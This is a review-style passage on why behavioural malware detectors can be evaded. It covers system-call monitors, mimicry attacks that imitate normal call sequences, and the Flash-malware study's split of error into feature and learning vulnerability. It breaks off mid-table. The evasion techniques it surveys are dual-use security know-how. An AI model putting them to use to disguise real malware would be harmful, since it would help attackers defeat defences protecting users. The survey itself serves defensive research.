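# Feature Vulnerability in Behavioural Malware Detectors: Why a Better Classifier May Not Stop Evasion

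## How a behavioural detector turns a running program into a decision

A behavioural malware detector is security software that judges a program by what it does when it runs. The detector records the program's actions, reduces the record to a set of measurements called features, and passes these to a classifier, a function trained on known examples to label programs as malicious or benign. Antivirus companies use such detectors alongside older methods that examine a program's file without running it.

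Training a better classifier may not always stop malware from evading a behavioural detector. *The Naked Sun* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues, 2019) examines ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. It argues that attackers can make each running part of the ransomware resemble ordinary software on the features that detectors measure. When they succeed, even a more sophisticated classifier receives the same numbers for harmful and harmless activity. This weakness is called feature vulnerability. Seven lines of research, beginning in the 1990s, bear on how common it is and what can be done about it. To follow them, a reader needs to know how a detector gets from a program's first action to a verdict.

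### From program to trace

A program is a file of instructions. When a user opens it, the operating system loads the instructions into memory and starts a process, which is one running instance of the program. A large program may run as several processes at once. A process can do arithmetic in its own memory, but it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to read a file, send data over a network or start another process. Each request to the kernel is a system call. Programmers usually make system calls indirectly, through the ready-made functions of an application programming interface (API), and a single API call may lead to several system calls or none. *Malware Detection based on API Calls* (2026), a reproducibility study, describes API calls as the interface between applications and the kernel, which is why they carry so much information about behaviour.

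Monitoring software can log these calls as they happen, and the log of one run is called a trace. A trace may include system calls, API calls, file changes, network connections and changes to the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Researchers usually collect traces in a sandbox, an isolated machine where they can run thousands of malware samples safely. A detector that protects an endpoint, meaning a computer in ordinary use, has to use the trace recorded on that computer, because running every program in a sandbox first would keep the user waiting. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, found that detectors do much worse on endpoint traces than on sandbox traces.

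### Why behaviour looked hard to disguise

Static analysis inspects a program's file instead of watching the program run. Its oldest form compares the file with signatures, which are patterns taken from malware that analysts have already examined. A signature can therefore catch only what someone has seen before, as Park and Yener (2020) point out in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*. Malware authors can also change the file without changing what it does. Packing, for instance, compresses or encrypts the code so that it becomes readable only once the program starts. With automatic tools, an author can produce thousands of variants that look different but do the same thing.

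Behavioural analysis avoids much of this, since a packed program still has to act. Ransomware must read the victim's files and replace them with encrypted ones, and a program that steals documents must open them and send them somewhere. De Gaspari and colleagues summarise the usual view that behaviour is "difficult to alter without breaking core functionality", which made it seem a reliable fingerprint. *Distilling LLM Ensemble Annotations for Weakly Supervised Malware Classification Using QLoRA* (2026) still describes behavioural features as more robust than static ones and less affected by packing, but it also lists drawbacks, including heavy computation and malware that recognises a sandbox and behaves differently there.

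Malware must act to do harm, but this does not guarantee that a particular set of measurements will distinguish its actions from those of other software, because the classifier works only from a summary of what a program does.

In commercial products, the behavioural detector usually comes last. Kaya and colleagues describe a chain in which blocklists and signatures are applied first, then classifiers that examine the file, and only programs still undecided reach the behavioural detector. It therefore gets the harder cases, and because the program is already running on the user's machine by then, a miss means an infection.

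### From trace to four numbers

Most classifiers cannot use a raw trace, which may have many thousands of entries and varies in length between programs. They need a feature vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) gives a recent example. A sandbox runs a Windows program and produces a report on its processes, files, registry changes, API calls and network traffic. Software then turns the report into a graph, with five types of node for the things involved and seven types of link for what they did to one another, and computes 55 features from it. Three classifiers, each built from many decision trees, vote using only those 55 numbers. A language model then writes an explanation for the analyst.

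The loss is easier to see in a smaller, invented example. A backup program copies three files into an archive, using a helper process to write it, and then sends the archive to an office server.

| Time | Process | Action | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:01 | main | read file | letter.docx |
| 09:00:01 | main | read file | budget.xlsx |
| 09:00:02 | main | read file | photo.jpg |
| 09:00:04 | helper | write file | archive.tmp |
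| 09:00:05 | helper | rename file | archive.tmp to monday.zip |
| 09:00:06 | main | open connection | office backup server |

If the detector counts files read, files written, files renamed and network connections opened, the program's feature vector is (3, 1, 1, 1).

The vector does not record the order of events, so it would be the same if the program had contacted the server before reading anything. It also omits the arguments, including the names of the files and the identity of the server, and does not show whether the run took five seconds or five days. Because the detector added the two processes' actions together, the vector does not show which process did what. Had the detector kept a separate vector for each process, the main process would have scored (3, 0, 0, 1) and the helper (0, 1, 1, 0), and neither vector would describe a backup. The unit of analysis is the scope over which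 the detector adds up actions, such as a process, a group of processes or a whole machine, and the choice matters a good deal in the research on ransomware.

Designers can keep more detail than this. Park and Yener list features built from n-grams, short runs of consecutive calls that preserve some of the order. *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (2026) describes an earlier system that recorded the sequence of API calls, their frequency and their input arguments. Each addition requires more storage and computation, and gives the classifier more detail that may be specific to the machine where the trace was recorded.

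A second program might read three private letters, write them into one file, rename it and send it to a stranger. Its vector would also be (3, 1, 1, 1). Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) provide a notation for this in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. A feature mapping φ takes an object z, here a program, to its feature vector x, so that φ(z) = x, and the classifier g takes the vector to a label. For a behavioural detector, φ includes running the program, so the result can vary with the machine. If two programs a and b have φ(a) = φ(b), then g(φ(a)) = g(φ(b)) for every possible g, so no amount of training will separate them. One such coincidence does little damage. It becomes a problem if malware authors can produce it deliberately, at values that are common among benign programs.

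### The threshold and the cost of false alarms

To train a classifier, a developer collects vectors from programs labelled malicious or benign and fits a function that separates the two groups. The labels are estimates. Kaya and colleagues, for example, counted a test sample as malware if more than five antivirus engines flagged it. The trained function usually returns a score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold. If the vector (3, 1, 1, 1) scores 0.4, the detector lets the program pass at a threshold of 0.5 but raises an alarm at 0.3.

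Raising the threshold makes a detector flag fewer benign programs but miss more malicious ones. The true-positive rate is the share of malicious programs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign programs that it flags. The true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate, since a detector that flags everything catches all malware. Researchers therefore often fix the false-positive rate, commonly at 1%, and report the true-positive rate at that level. At a 1% false-positive rate, random guessing would catch 1% of malware.

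On a network with 10,000 benign programs, a false-positive rate of 1% means 100 false alarms. If the network also holds 100 malicious programs and the detector catches 99 of them, about half of all alarms are false. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) uses this ratio to illustrate the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a detector by its error rates while ignoring how rare malware is. With only 10 malicious programs instead of 100, roughly one alarm in eleven would be genuine. Accuracy is also misleading here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time on the network with 100 malicious programs.

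Stefan Axelsson made the base-rate argument for intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022) judged in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that it still held, because most machine-learning detectors had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, and rare exceptions were as low as one in a thousand.

High detection rates on ordinary malware are also weak evidence that a detector's features will resist evasion. Canali, Lanzi and colleagues (2012), in *A quantitative study of accuracy in system call-based malware detection*, remarked that published techniques promised similarly high rates even though they modelled malicious activity in very different ways. If very different summaries of behaviour all do well on malware that was not written to look benign, those rates do little to show which summary would withstand deliberate evasion.

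### Evasion and retraining

Evasion means changing malware so that a trained detector labels it benign. It differs from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. A score just below the detection threshold is enough for evasion, so the malware need not look entirely benign. The defender cannot simply lower the threshold, because this would raise the false alarm rate, and each extra percentage point is a burden. In mimicry, a special case of evasion, the malware's feature values match those of benign programs, so any threshold low enough to catch it will also flag those programs.

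The difficulty of evasion depends partly on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model. This assumption is seldom realistic, but it tests the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit samples and observe the outputs. Gray-box covers everything in between, a range so wide that Park and Yener ask researchers to define it in each study.

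The knowledge that matters most for feature vulnerability is the list of features. Vassilev and colleagues identify knowledge of this list as a significant assumption in cybersecurity, where developers extract features before they train a model. Pierazzi and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the features and can gather comparable data can already attempt mimicry. Such an attacker does not need the classifier's parameters, so keeping the model secret or replacing it gives less protection than one might expect.

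The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer produces evasive samples, labels them as malicious, adds them to the training data and retrains the classifier. Some authors use the term only for a procedure that generates fresh samples throughout training, and call a single round "adversarial retraining". Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few defences that have proved resilient. Using stronger attacks to make the samples produces a more resistant model, but the model usually loses some accuracy on ordinary data, and generating samples repeatedly takes a lot of computation.

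Adversarial training changes g but not φ. If the evasive samples have feature values that are rare among benign programs, the classifier can learn to label those values malicious with few false positives. But if they have the same feature vectors as many benign programs, those vectors appear in the training data under both labels, and the classifier will get some of the programs wrong whichever label it assigns.

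### Changing numbers and changing programs

Much research on evasion alters the numbers in a feature vector until the classifier's output changes, without modifying an actual program. Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of possible vectors the feature space and the set of real objects, here working programs, the problem space. A detector easily converts each program it examines into a vector, but converting a vector back into a working program is hard, because many programs may share a vector and some vectors match no program.

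For example, it is easy to edit the backup program's vector from (3, 1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1, 1), but a program that reads no files cannot back them up. A modified program must still do its job, and the modification must survive any clean-up the detector performs before measuring. The program should also look plausible to a human analyst. Meeting these conditions tends to change other measurements, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. An attacker who aims for x + δ therefore ends up at x + δ + η, where η is the sum of the unintended changes and may raise or lower the score.

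Their analysis shows that a real program can be changed to evade the classifier only if some permitted change to its feature vector fools the classifier. Finding such a change is not sufficient, because there may be no working program that produces the altered vector. A demonstration on vectors alone therefore shows only that a detector might be open to evasion, and confirming this requires a working program that the detector passes. Park and Yener conclude that an evasive vector, unlike an evasive program, poses no immediate threat.

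The same caution applies to defences. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether altered vectors, which are easy to produce, could replace real modified programs in retraining. Their malware detector recognised 76% of a set of modified, working malware files. Retraining on altered vectors left that figure between 75% and 77%, and quadrupling the number of vectors made no difference. Retraining on real modified files raised it to 95%. The altered vectors didn't help because they had moved in directions that real modifications did not take.

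In another part of the study, on traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), altered vectors worked as well as realistic examples. Both brought detection of the evasive traffic to 100% on all three datasets, and the two kinds of change pointed in nearly the same direction. A result in feature space therefore sometimes carries over to real objects, but only a test on those objects can show whether it does. The malware detector in this study used static features of the file, so its percentages may not apply to behavioural detectors, although the difficulty of getting from numbers back to programs is common to both. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues for generating the training examples directly in the problem space despite this difficulty. Doing so is slower. In the experiments of Dyrmishi and colleagues, one real modified file took about 45 seconds to make, while the fastest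 altered vector took two thousandths of a second.

Retraining may therefore have failed because the examples were unrealistic, so the features are not necessarily to blame. Changing one thing at a time helps to identify the cause. If a different classifier catches the evasive malware using the same features and training data, the original classifier was at fault. If the original classifier catches it once realistic evasive samples are added to the training data, the data was at fault. If the errors persist through both changes because malicious and benign programs share the same feature vectors, the detector has to measure something else. Few experiments separate these three causes so cleanly, but we can still ask which one explains the evasion in each.

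## System-call monitors of the 1990s and 2000s

Some early behavioural detectors guarded Unix servers against intruders. An attacker who finds a flaw in a mail server may be able to take over the running process and misuse its privileges. The harmful actions then come from a program that the machine's owner installed and trusts. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues proposed catching such takeovers by learning which system calls a program normally makes and looking for departures. They took the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones.

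Their monitor was an anomaly detector: it learned only from normal activity and treated anything unfamiliar as a possible attack. Such a detector can catch previously unseen attacks, but it also flags harmless activity missing from its training data. The group monitored only processes that run as root, the Unix account with full control over the machine. These processes can do the most harm, and their range of normal behaviour is fairly narrow.

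### A window of a few calls

The monitor kept a separate database of normal behaviour for each program, containing the names of its system calls and partial information about their order. It discarded the calls' arguments, their timing and everything the program did between them. Forrest and colleagues recognised that some intrusions might show up only in the discarded information, but they wanted to find out how well the simplest version would work.

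To fill the database, the monitor slides a window along a normal trace and records which calls follow which, and at what distance. The group illustrated this with eight harmless calls, in which a program opens and reads files, sets up regions of memory (mmap), checks a resource limit (getrlimit) and closes a file:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

A window of four calls gives the following database.

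| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | none |

Suppose that a new trace has open as its fourth call instead of mmap. This creates four pairs that are not in the table: the first open with the new open three places later, read with the new open two places later, the new open with another open directly after it, and the new open with getrlimit two places later. A trace of L calls, with pairs up to k places apart, contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. Here that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so the mismatch rate is 4 out of 18, or 22%.

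For their main test, Forrest and colleagues sent 112 artificial messages through sendmail, a mail-delivery program, and recorded more than 1.5 million system calls. At a window length of six, the database built from these calls held only about 1,500 pairs, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other ordinary programs had mismatch rates of roughly 5% to 32% against the sendmail database. Three successful attacks on sendmail, and one on the printing program lpr, had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2% against the databases for those programs. These rates are low, but the normal messages produced no mismatches, partly because the database had been built from them. The group set no alarm threshold, so it could not report a false-positive rate.

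They also described attacks they expected to miss. For instance, an intruder might seize a file just before a program restricts access to it. If the program detects no error, it makes its normal calls and no mismatch occurs.

### Four models of the same calls

A list of familiar pairs is about the simplest model for such data, so a stronger model was an obvious thing to try. *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) compared four models on about 91 million system calls from eight programs, one of them recorded at two universities. Much of the data came from real use, including fifteen months of print jobs at the University of New Mexico. Some intrusions were buffer overflows, which write past the end of a memory area and can plant the attacker's instructions there. Other intrusions used programs with hidden back doors or tied up a machine's resources.

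One of the models, stide, was the New Mexico group's own revision of the 1996 monitor and stored whole windows instead of pairs. In the eight-call example, the altered trace contains five windows of four calls, four of which never occur in the normal trace. The hidden Markov model, at the other extreme, represents a program as a set of unobserved states, each with its own probabilities for the next call and the next state.

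| Model | What counts as a mismatch | Intrusions detected | Training on the largest data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| stide | A window of six calls that is absent from the normal data | 96.9% | A few hours |
| t-stide | The same, or a window that makes up less than 0.001% of the normal data | 96.9% | A few hours |
| RIPPER | A call that breaks a learned rule about what follows the preceding calls | 95.3% | A few hours |
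| Hidden Markov model | A call that the model could produce only by an improbable step | 96.9% | About two months |

The detection figures are averages across the data sets, at a threshold that Warrender and colleagues chose for each model. The models differed somewhat more in their false-positive rates. The hidden Markov models had the best accuracy on average, and t-stide consistently did worse than the others. But the same model's false-positive rate could vary by orders of magnitude between programs. Sendmail, the most complicated program, and the New Mexico print jobs had the highest rates. Warrender and colleagues concluded that simple models were good enough for these data, and that researchers had perhaps paid too much attention to modelling and too little to what they recorded.

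The experiment supports the first of those conclusions better than the second. All four models used the same stream of call names, so the comparison could not show what a different stream would have added. Warrender and colleagues also cautioned that they had few data sets and had not tested for statistical significance. They took the intrusions from public advisories and did not adapt them to get past a monitor, so the detection rates give little indication of how well the models would resist evasion.

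### Intrusions made of familiar sequences

In 2001 David Wagner and Drew Dean sketched how an intruder might imitate a program's normal system calls. Wagner and Soto developed the idea in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), calling it a "mimicry attack". The name continues the comparison with the immune system, since a successful mimic is mistaken for part of the body.

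They studied pH, a Linux descendant of the 1996 monitor, because its full source code was available. After they trained it on two days of normal downloads from a file server, pH detected an existing attack on that server. They then looked for a version that pH would accept. The original attack could not be disguised to pass, because some of its calls never occurred in the server's normal use, but a variant with a similarly harmful effect did pass. Every window in the variant was already in the database, so it produced no mismatches even under stide and would have passed at any alarm threshold. Stide is stricter than pH because a window can consist of pairs that each occurred somewhere, even if the whole window never did.

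The monitor's choice of features made this possible. It ignored arguments, so opening an innocuous file and opening the password file produced the same entry in the trace. It also ignored return values, so a call that failed or achieved nothing counted the same as one that did real work. And it compared only a few neighbouring calls at a time, so a trace could pass even if the server could never have produced the whole sequence. Wagner and Soto advised designers to record arguments and error codes, and to keep the database of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible.

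Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002), in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, independently reached a similar result by a different method. They showed that an attacker could alter common attacks so that an anomaly detector would miss them as they happened.

The length of the window affects what such a detector can miss. Tan and Maxion (2002) examined why stide seemed to need windows of six calls, and traced the reason to the attacks used for testing. To detect an attack, the window must be at least as long as the attack's shortest run of calls that never appeared in training. In the eight-call example, read is followed directly by mmap, and mmap by close, but the run "read, mmap, close" never occurs. A window of three calls would flag that run, but a window of two would accept it. Longer windows make normal behaviour harder to learn, however, because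 there are many more possible sequences. When Warrender and colleagues went from six calls to ten, stide's average results became slightly worse, although it had more training data.

The practical threat from mimicry remained uncertain. Wagner and Soto had tested one attack on one program, and they had checked the altered sequence against a database of normal behaviour without running it as a live attack. They also assumed that an intruder could predict most of the target's database by studying similar machines. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008), in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, thought this would be harder than it sounded, because only 29% of the call sequences in one university's profile of the printing program also appeared in New Mexico's. But on three machines with the same version of the operating system, they found that the profiles of the same programs differed in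 only 22% to 25% of their pairs, and an intruder needs only enough shared behaviour to disguise an attack.

### Adding arguments, return addresses and call stacks

Researchers responded largely by recording more. The obvious gap was the arguments to system calls, which Chen and colleagues demonstrated with attacks that changed only the arguments and kept the same sequence of calls. Tandon and Chan added rules about arguments to a sequence monitor. Forrest and colleagues report in their 2008 review that this system detected more attacks but ran four to ten times more slowly. Christopher Kruegel and his co-workers dropped the sequence and modelled only the arguments, including the length of text strings and the characters in them. Their method took little computation and worked well, mainly against buffer overflows.

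Models of this kind check whether an argument is typical for the program. They work well against attacks that need strange values, such as an unusually long string, but a harmful request with ordinary arguments is harder to catch.

Other monitors used the processor's program counter to record where in the program each system call came from. Sekar and colleagues used these locations to build a finite-state automaton, in which each state is a place in the code and each system call is a transition between states. The automaton captures loops and long-range order that a short window misses. It improved detection and reduced false alarms, and its profile stabilised about ten times faster than that of a window-based monitor.

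The VtPath system added return addresses from the call stack, which records the functions waiting to resume and where each will continue. Forrest and colleagues credit it with better detection and fewer false alarms at no extra overhead.

When a monitor also checks call locations and return addresses, an intruder has to imitate the program's path through its own code as well as the names of its calls. This is harder, but Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues, in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, observed that nobody knew how much it constrained an intruder, and they demonstrated a way to evade such monitors. These checks would also miss an attack that changes only arguments, because the program still makes its usual calls from the usual places.

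Some researchers worked out the permitted calls from the program's code instead of observing its runs. This eliminates false alarms, since a program cannot depart from its own code unless someone interferes with it. But many attacks exploit legitimate code that rarely runs, and a monitor built this way allows them. Monitors that followed individual machine instructions detected attacks better, but with a runtime overhead of up to 50%.

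By 2008 Forrest and colleagues had come to think that an intruder who could corrupt a program's memory could evade virtually any system-call monitor if the machine had no other defence. Primary Response, a commercial product based on their method, combined two layers of defence. The first blocked the injection of foreign code, and the second blocked anomalous file operations, which it identified partly from a profile of their arguments.

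### Modelling or measurement

A better model might have caught some mimicry from the call names alone. Every window in the sequence that Wagner and Soto found was familiar, but the sequence as a whole may have been unlike any normal trace of the server. A model that read longer stretches could perhaps have rejected it. Wagner and Soto expected their approach to work against hidden Markov models, neural networks and finite automata as well, but they tested it only on monitors that check short runs of calls. Neural networks that read much longer sequences of calls came later.

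For attacks that change only system-call arguments, the data the monitors recorded limited detection. These attacks produce the same call names as normal use, so no model of those names could distinguish the attacks from normal use.

The automata allow a more direct comparison of the two explanations because the type of model stayed the same while the measurements changed. Forrest and colleagues report that an automaton built from call names alone did not dramatically improve detection or reduce false alarms, whereas one that also used the program counter did both. This supports Warrender and colleagues' view about the choice of data better than their own experiment could, although it concerns detection in general and not attacks designed to defeat the new feature.

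Retraining can't settle the matter here, because an anomaly detector isn't trained on malicious examples, so a developer has no such set to extend with evasive ones. The nearest equivalent would be to delete an evasive intrusion's windows from the database of normal behaviour. But the server also produces those windows in its ordinary work, so the monitor would then raise alarms whenever the server did that work again. Unlike later research on Flash files, the experiments therefore do not separate the error under attack that retraining could remove from the error that would remain.

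## Flash files: feature vulnerability defined and measured

Maiorca, Demontis and colleagues found a way to divide that error in a study of malicious Flash files. They circulated the study in 2017 and published a revised version in 2020 as *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*. Their detector used static features, so their results may not carry over to behavioural detectors. But their definition of feature vulnerability applies to any detector that turns its input into a feature vector, and De Gaspari and colleagues later used the idea to explain how ransomware could evade behavioural detectors.

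Flash was Adobe's format for video, animation and interactive content on web pages. Attackers used malicious Flash files to exploit flaws in Adobe's player and install other malware. A Flash file consists of tags, which define items such as images, sounds and buttons, and it often includes code written in ActionScript. The group's detector, FlashBuster, counted occurrences of 14 kinds of tag and of 4,724 classes and methods from Flash's official programming interface. Each file's feature vector recorded, for example, how many images the file contained and how often its code named a function for handling raw data.

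### Blind spots and mimicry

A classifier has to label every possible feature vector, including vectors unlike anything in its training data. Regions with little or no training data are called blind spots. Labels there are largely arbitrary because they barely affect the training error. In blind-spot evasion, an attacker alters malware until its vector falls into a blind spot that the classifier labels benign. Retraining on the altered samples should help, because few benign files have similar feature values.

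Retraining cannot stop mimicry, because the altered malware has the same feature values as benign files. A single evasive sample is not enough to tell whether the cause is mimicry or a weakness in the classifier, since the classifier labels a malicious file as benign in both cases.

Some of the same researchers had already tried to close blind spots in advance. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015), in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, combined a classifier trained on both classes with classifiers trained on only one. This drew a tighter boundary around legitimate samples. In tests on spam and malware, it improved resistance to evasion without much loss of ordinary accuracy. A tighter boundary leaves attackers less empty space, but it cannot exclude malware whose feature values match those of legitimate samples.

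### Dividing the error

The definition of feature vulnerability relies on the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can reach on given features and data. Suppose that 90% of the files with a certain feature vector are benign and 10% are malicious. A classifier must give them all the same label, and the better choice is "benign", which is wrong for 10% of them. The Bayes error is this unavoidable error averaged over all feature vectors, i.e. the expected value of 1 − max_c p(y = c | x), where p(y = c | x) is the probability that an input with features x belongs to class c. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) proposes that people who don't want others to train on their data could alter it to raise its Bayes error.

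Maiorca and colleagues compared the best classifier before an attack with the best classifier after it:

E_a(f*) − E(f*) = [E_a(f′) − E(f*)] + [E_a(f*) − E_a(f′)]

Each file has a feature vector x and a true label y, drawn from a probability distribution p(x, y). E(f) is the expected share of files from that distribution that a classifier f mislabels. The attack is a function a that changes x into a(x), and E_a(f) is the error of f after this change. The classifier f* has the lowest possible error on the original data, and f′ has the lowest possible error on the altered data, so E(f*) and E_a(f′) are the Bayes errors before and after the attack.

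The left side is the total rise in the original classifier's error. The first bracket on the right is the feature vulnerability, the rise in the Bayes error, which even the best classifier on these features cannot avoid. The second bracket is the learning vulnerability, the part of the error that retraining on the attack samples could remove. The equation is always true because the two E_a(f′) terms cancel, but it is informative because f′ is the best possible classifier on the altered data.

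In an invented example, a detector's features can take only three values, A, B and C. Half the files are benign and have the value A, and the other half are malicious and have the value B. No file has the value C, which f* happens to label benign. Before the attack, f* makes no mistakes, so E(f*) = 0. An attacker then alters the malware but not the benign files.

| Where the malware moves | E_a(f*) | E_a(f′) | Feature vulnerability | Learning vulnerability |
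|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All to A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60% to A, 40% to C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If all the malware moves to C, f* misses it, and its error is 0.5 because malware makes up half of the files. The best new classifier, f′, labels C malicious and makes no mistakes. If all the malware moves to A, half of the files there are malicious, so f′ is wrong about half of them whichever label it gives them. In the mixed case, out of every 100 files, 50 benign and 30 malicious files have the value A, and 20 malicious files have the value C. f′ catches the 20 at C but misses the 30 at A, because most files at A are benign and it labels them all benign.

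The original classifier misses every malicious file in all three cases, so its detection rate under attack does not indicate whether the features or the training are at fault.

Both terms depend on the attack. Suppose the developer responds to the first attack by labelling C malicious, and the attacker then moves everything to A. The feature vulnerability rises from 0 to 0.5, although the features have not changed. A low value for one attack therefore does not guarantee a low value for the next. The learning vulnerability also depends partly on luck. If f* had labelled C malicious from the start, the first attack would have failed, and the learning vulnerability in the mixed case would have been 0 instead of 0.2.

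The size of the terms also depends on how common malware is. If 1% of files were malicious and all of them moved to A, the feature vulnerability would be only 0.01, even though every malicious file would evade detection.

### Limits that hold for every classifier

No classifier can distinguish two programs that share a feature vector, because it receives the same input for both. Answering at random does not help. In the mixed case above, always answering "benign" at A produces 30 errors per 100 files, while tossing a coin there would produce 40 on average.

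Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extended this reasoning to attackers who can choose among many changes. They call two examples from opposite classes "adversarially indistinguishable" if the permitted changes can bring both to the same point. No classifier can be right about both examples in such a pair. The more of these pairs one can form without reusing an example, the more errors every classifier must make.

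They proved that the best possible pairing gives the exact minimum error. For two equally common classes, this error is (1 − D)/2, where D is the smallest share of pairs that a classifier can still tell apart. If 60% of the malicious files in the invented example can reach A and the rest can only reach C, at most 60% of the pairs become indistinguishable, so D = 0.4 and the minimum error is 0.3, as in the table.

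Bhagoji and colleagues also found that image classifiers trained to resist attack did worse than this minimum, and that the gap widened as the permitted changes grew. Failure after retraining is therefore weak evidence about the features, because the training may have missed a better classifier. The classifier f′ in the formula is an ideal that an experiment can only approximate by retraining a particular kind of model.

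The gap between the theoretical limit and the best result is not always large. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) calculated an upper limit on the share of inputs for which a classifier's correct label can be proven to survive any permitted change. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the limit was 67.49%, and the best method by 2023 had reached 62.84%. Nobody has calculated a comparable limit for the Flash detector, so its retraining results are harder to interpret.

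### Two versions of the experiment

The 2017 and 2020 versions of the Flash study use different data and settings, and they reach different conclusions about whether the attack made malware more like benign files.

| | 2017 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 6,635, of which 2,209 malicious | 5,828, of which 1,593 malicious |
| Features used by the classifiers | The 50 that best separated the two classes | All, more than 4,000 |
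| Classifiers | Random forest, linear SVM, RBF SVM | The same three and a Laplacian SVM |
| False-positive rate in the attack tests | 5% | 1% |
| Malware detected by the SVMs after 100 changes | None | None |
| Malware detected by the random forest after 100 changes | About 40% | About 20% |
| Gain from adversarial training | Small | Almost none for two classifiers, significant for two |
| Overlap with benign files after the attack | Rose | Fell |

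A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. A linear SVM can produce only a flat boundary, while the RBF and Laplacian versions use different measures of similarity between files to produce curved ones.

In the 2020 version, the detector caught more than 90% of ordinary malware at a 1% false-positive rate. With each of the four classifiers, it beat Hidost, an earlier detector that measured only a file's structure, by 10 to 20 percentage points. Better features thus improved detection of ordinary malware whichever classifier used them, though the group did not test Hidost under attack.

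Maiorca and colleagues also disguised the malware with a widely used commercial tool. Without retraining, the classifiers still recognised 93% to 97% of the files with obfuscated code and 94% to 100% of the encrypted ones. They suspected that the training data already included files disguised with the same tool. The tool is also designed to hide code from readers, not to change the counts the detector uses.

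For the deliberate attack, an automated search chose which counts to raise in order to lower a file's score. The search could add tags and code references but not remove any, since removal might break the malware. An upper limit on each count ruled out absurd values. The attack on the SVMs assumed full knowledge of the detector, so it measured the worst case.

The search worked on feature vectors, so it did not show that working files could have them. In the 2020 version, the group added code references to some real files, ran them in a sandbox and found no change in behaviour, but they had not yet automated the same step for tags. The attack was therefore more realistic than changing numbers alone, but the detection rates were measured on vectors, not on a full set of working files.

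No SVM in either version detected any of the malware after 100 changes. The random forest did better, but its test was easier because the search could not run directly on a forest. The group instead created the samples to evade an SVM and then tried them on the forest. They acknowledged that an attack designed for the forest might succeed more often and did not conclude that forests are more secure.

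The forest's result is still evidence about the features. If the altered malware's feature vectors had exactly the same distribution as those of benign files, any classifier would flag both at the same rate, so a detector set to a 5% false-positive rate would catch about 5% of the malware. The forest caught about 40% in the 2017 version, and about 20% at a 1% false-positive rate in the 2020 version. The detector's existing features therefore still distinguished many of these samples from benign files.

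### What retraining changed

In 2017 the group retrained the random forest and the RBF SVM with 3,000 altered samples, which made them only slightly more resistant to the attack. The 2020 version used a more demanding procedure with up to ten rounds of retraining. In each round, the group altered 500 malware samples to evade the current classifier, then added them to its training data. The linear and RBF SVMs barely improved. The Laplacian SVM and the random forest became significantly more resistant, but Maiorca and colleagues still judged the protection insufficient for practical use.

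All four classifiers used the same features and training files, so feature vulnerability alone cannot explain why retraining helped only two of them. At least part of the error must have come from learning vulnerability. The group suggested that the two models that improved had learned boundaries better suited to attacks that change only a few features.

A linear SVM can fail even when the altered malware shares no values with benign files. Suppose the original malware has a count of 0, benign files have 5 and the altered malware has 10. No single cut-off puts both kinds of malware on one side and the benign files on the other. The RBF SVM can draw a curved boundary around the benign files, so this does not explain why it also failed to improve.

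Unrealistic training examples cannot explain the failure here, because the Flash group used the same kind of altered vector for retraining and testing. Such examples were a reason for failure in the experiments of Dyrmishi and colleagues. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) describes a similar problem with Android malware, where retraining on altered vectors did not give high resistance to attacks on the apps themselves.

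Retraining had little effect on ordinary detection in either version. In 2017 the group took this as a sign that the altered malware was still "considerably different" from the benign training files, since close imitations should have made the two classes harder to separate. That interpretation fits blind-spot evasion better than mimicry, even though the group blamed the features for the small gain in resistance in the same version.

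Retraining also improved the detection of later malware. In the 2017 version, the group trained on malware first seen before 2016 and tested on 787 samples from 2016. Retraining raised the RBF SVM's detection rate from 69.5% to 85.1% and the random forest's from 65.7% to 75%. The 2020 version repeated the test with 383 samples from 2017 and 2018.

| Classifier (2020 version) | Later malware detected before retraining | After retraining |
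|---|---|---|
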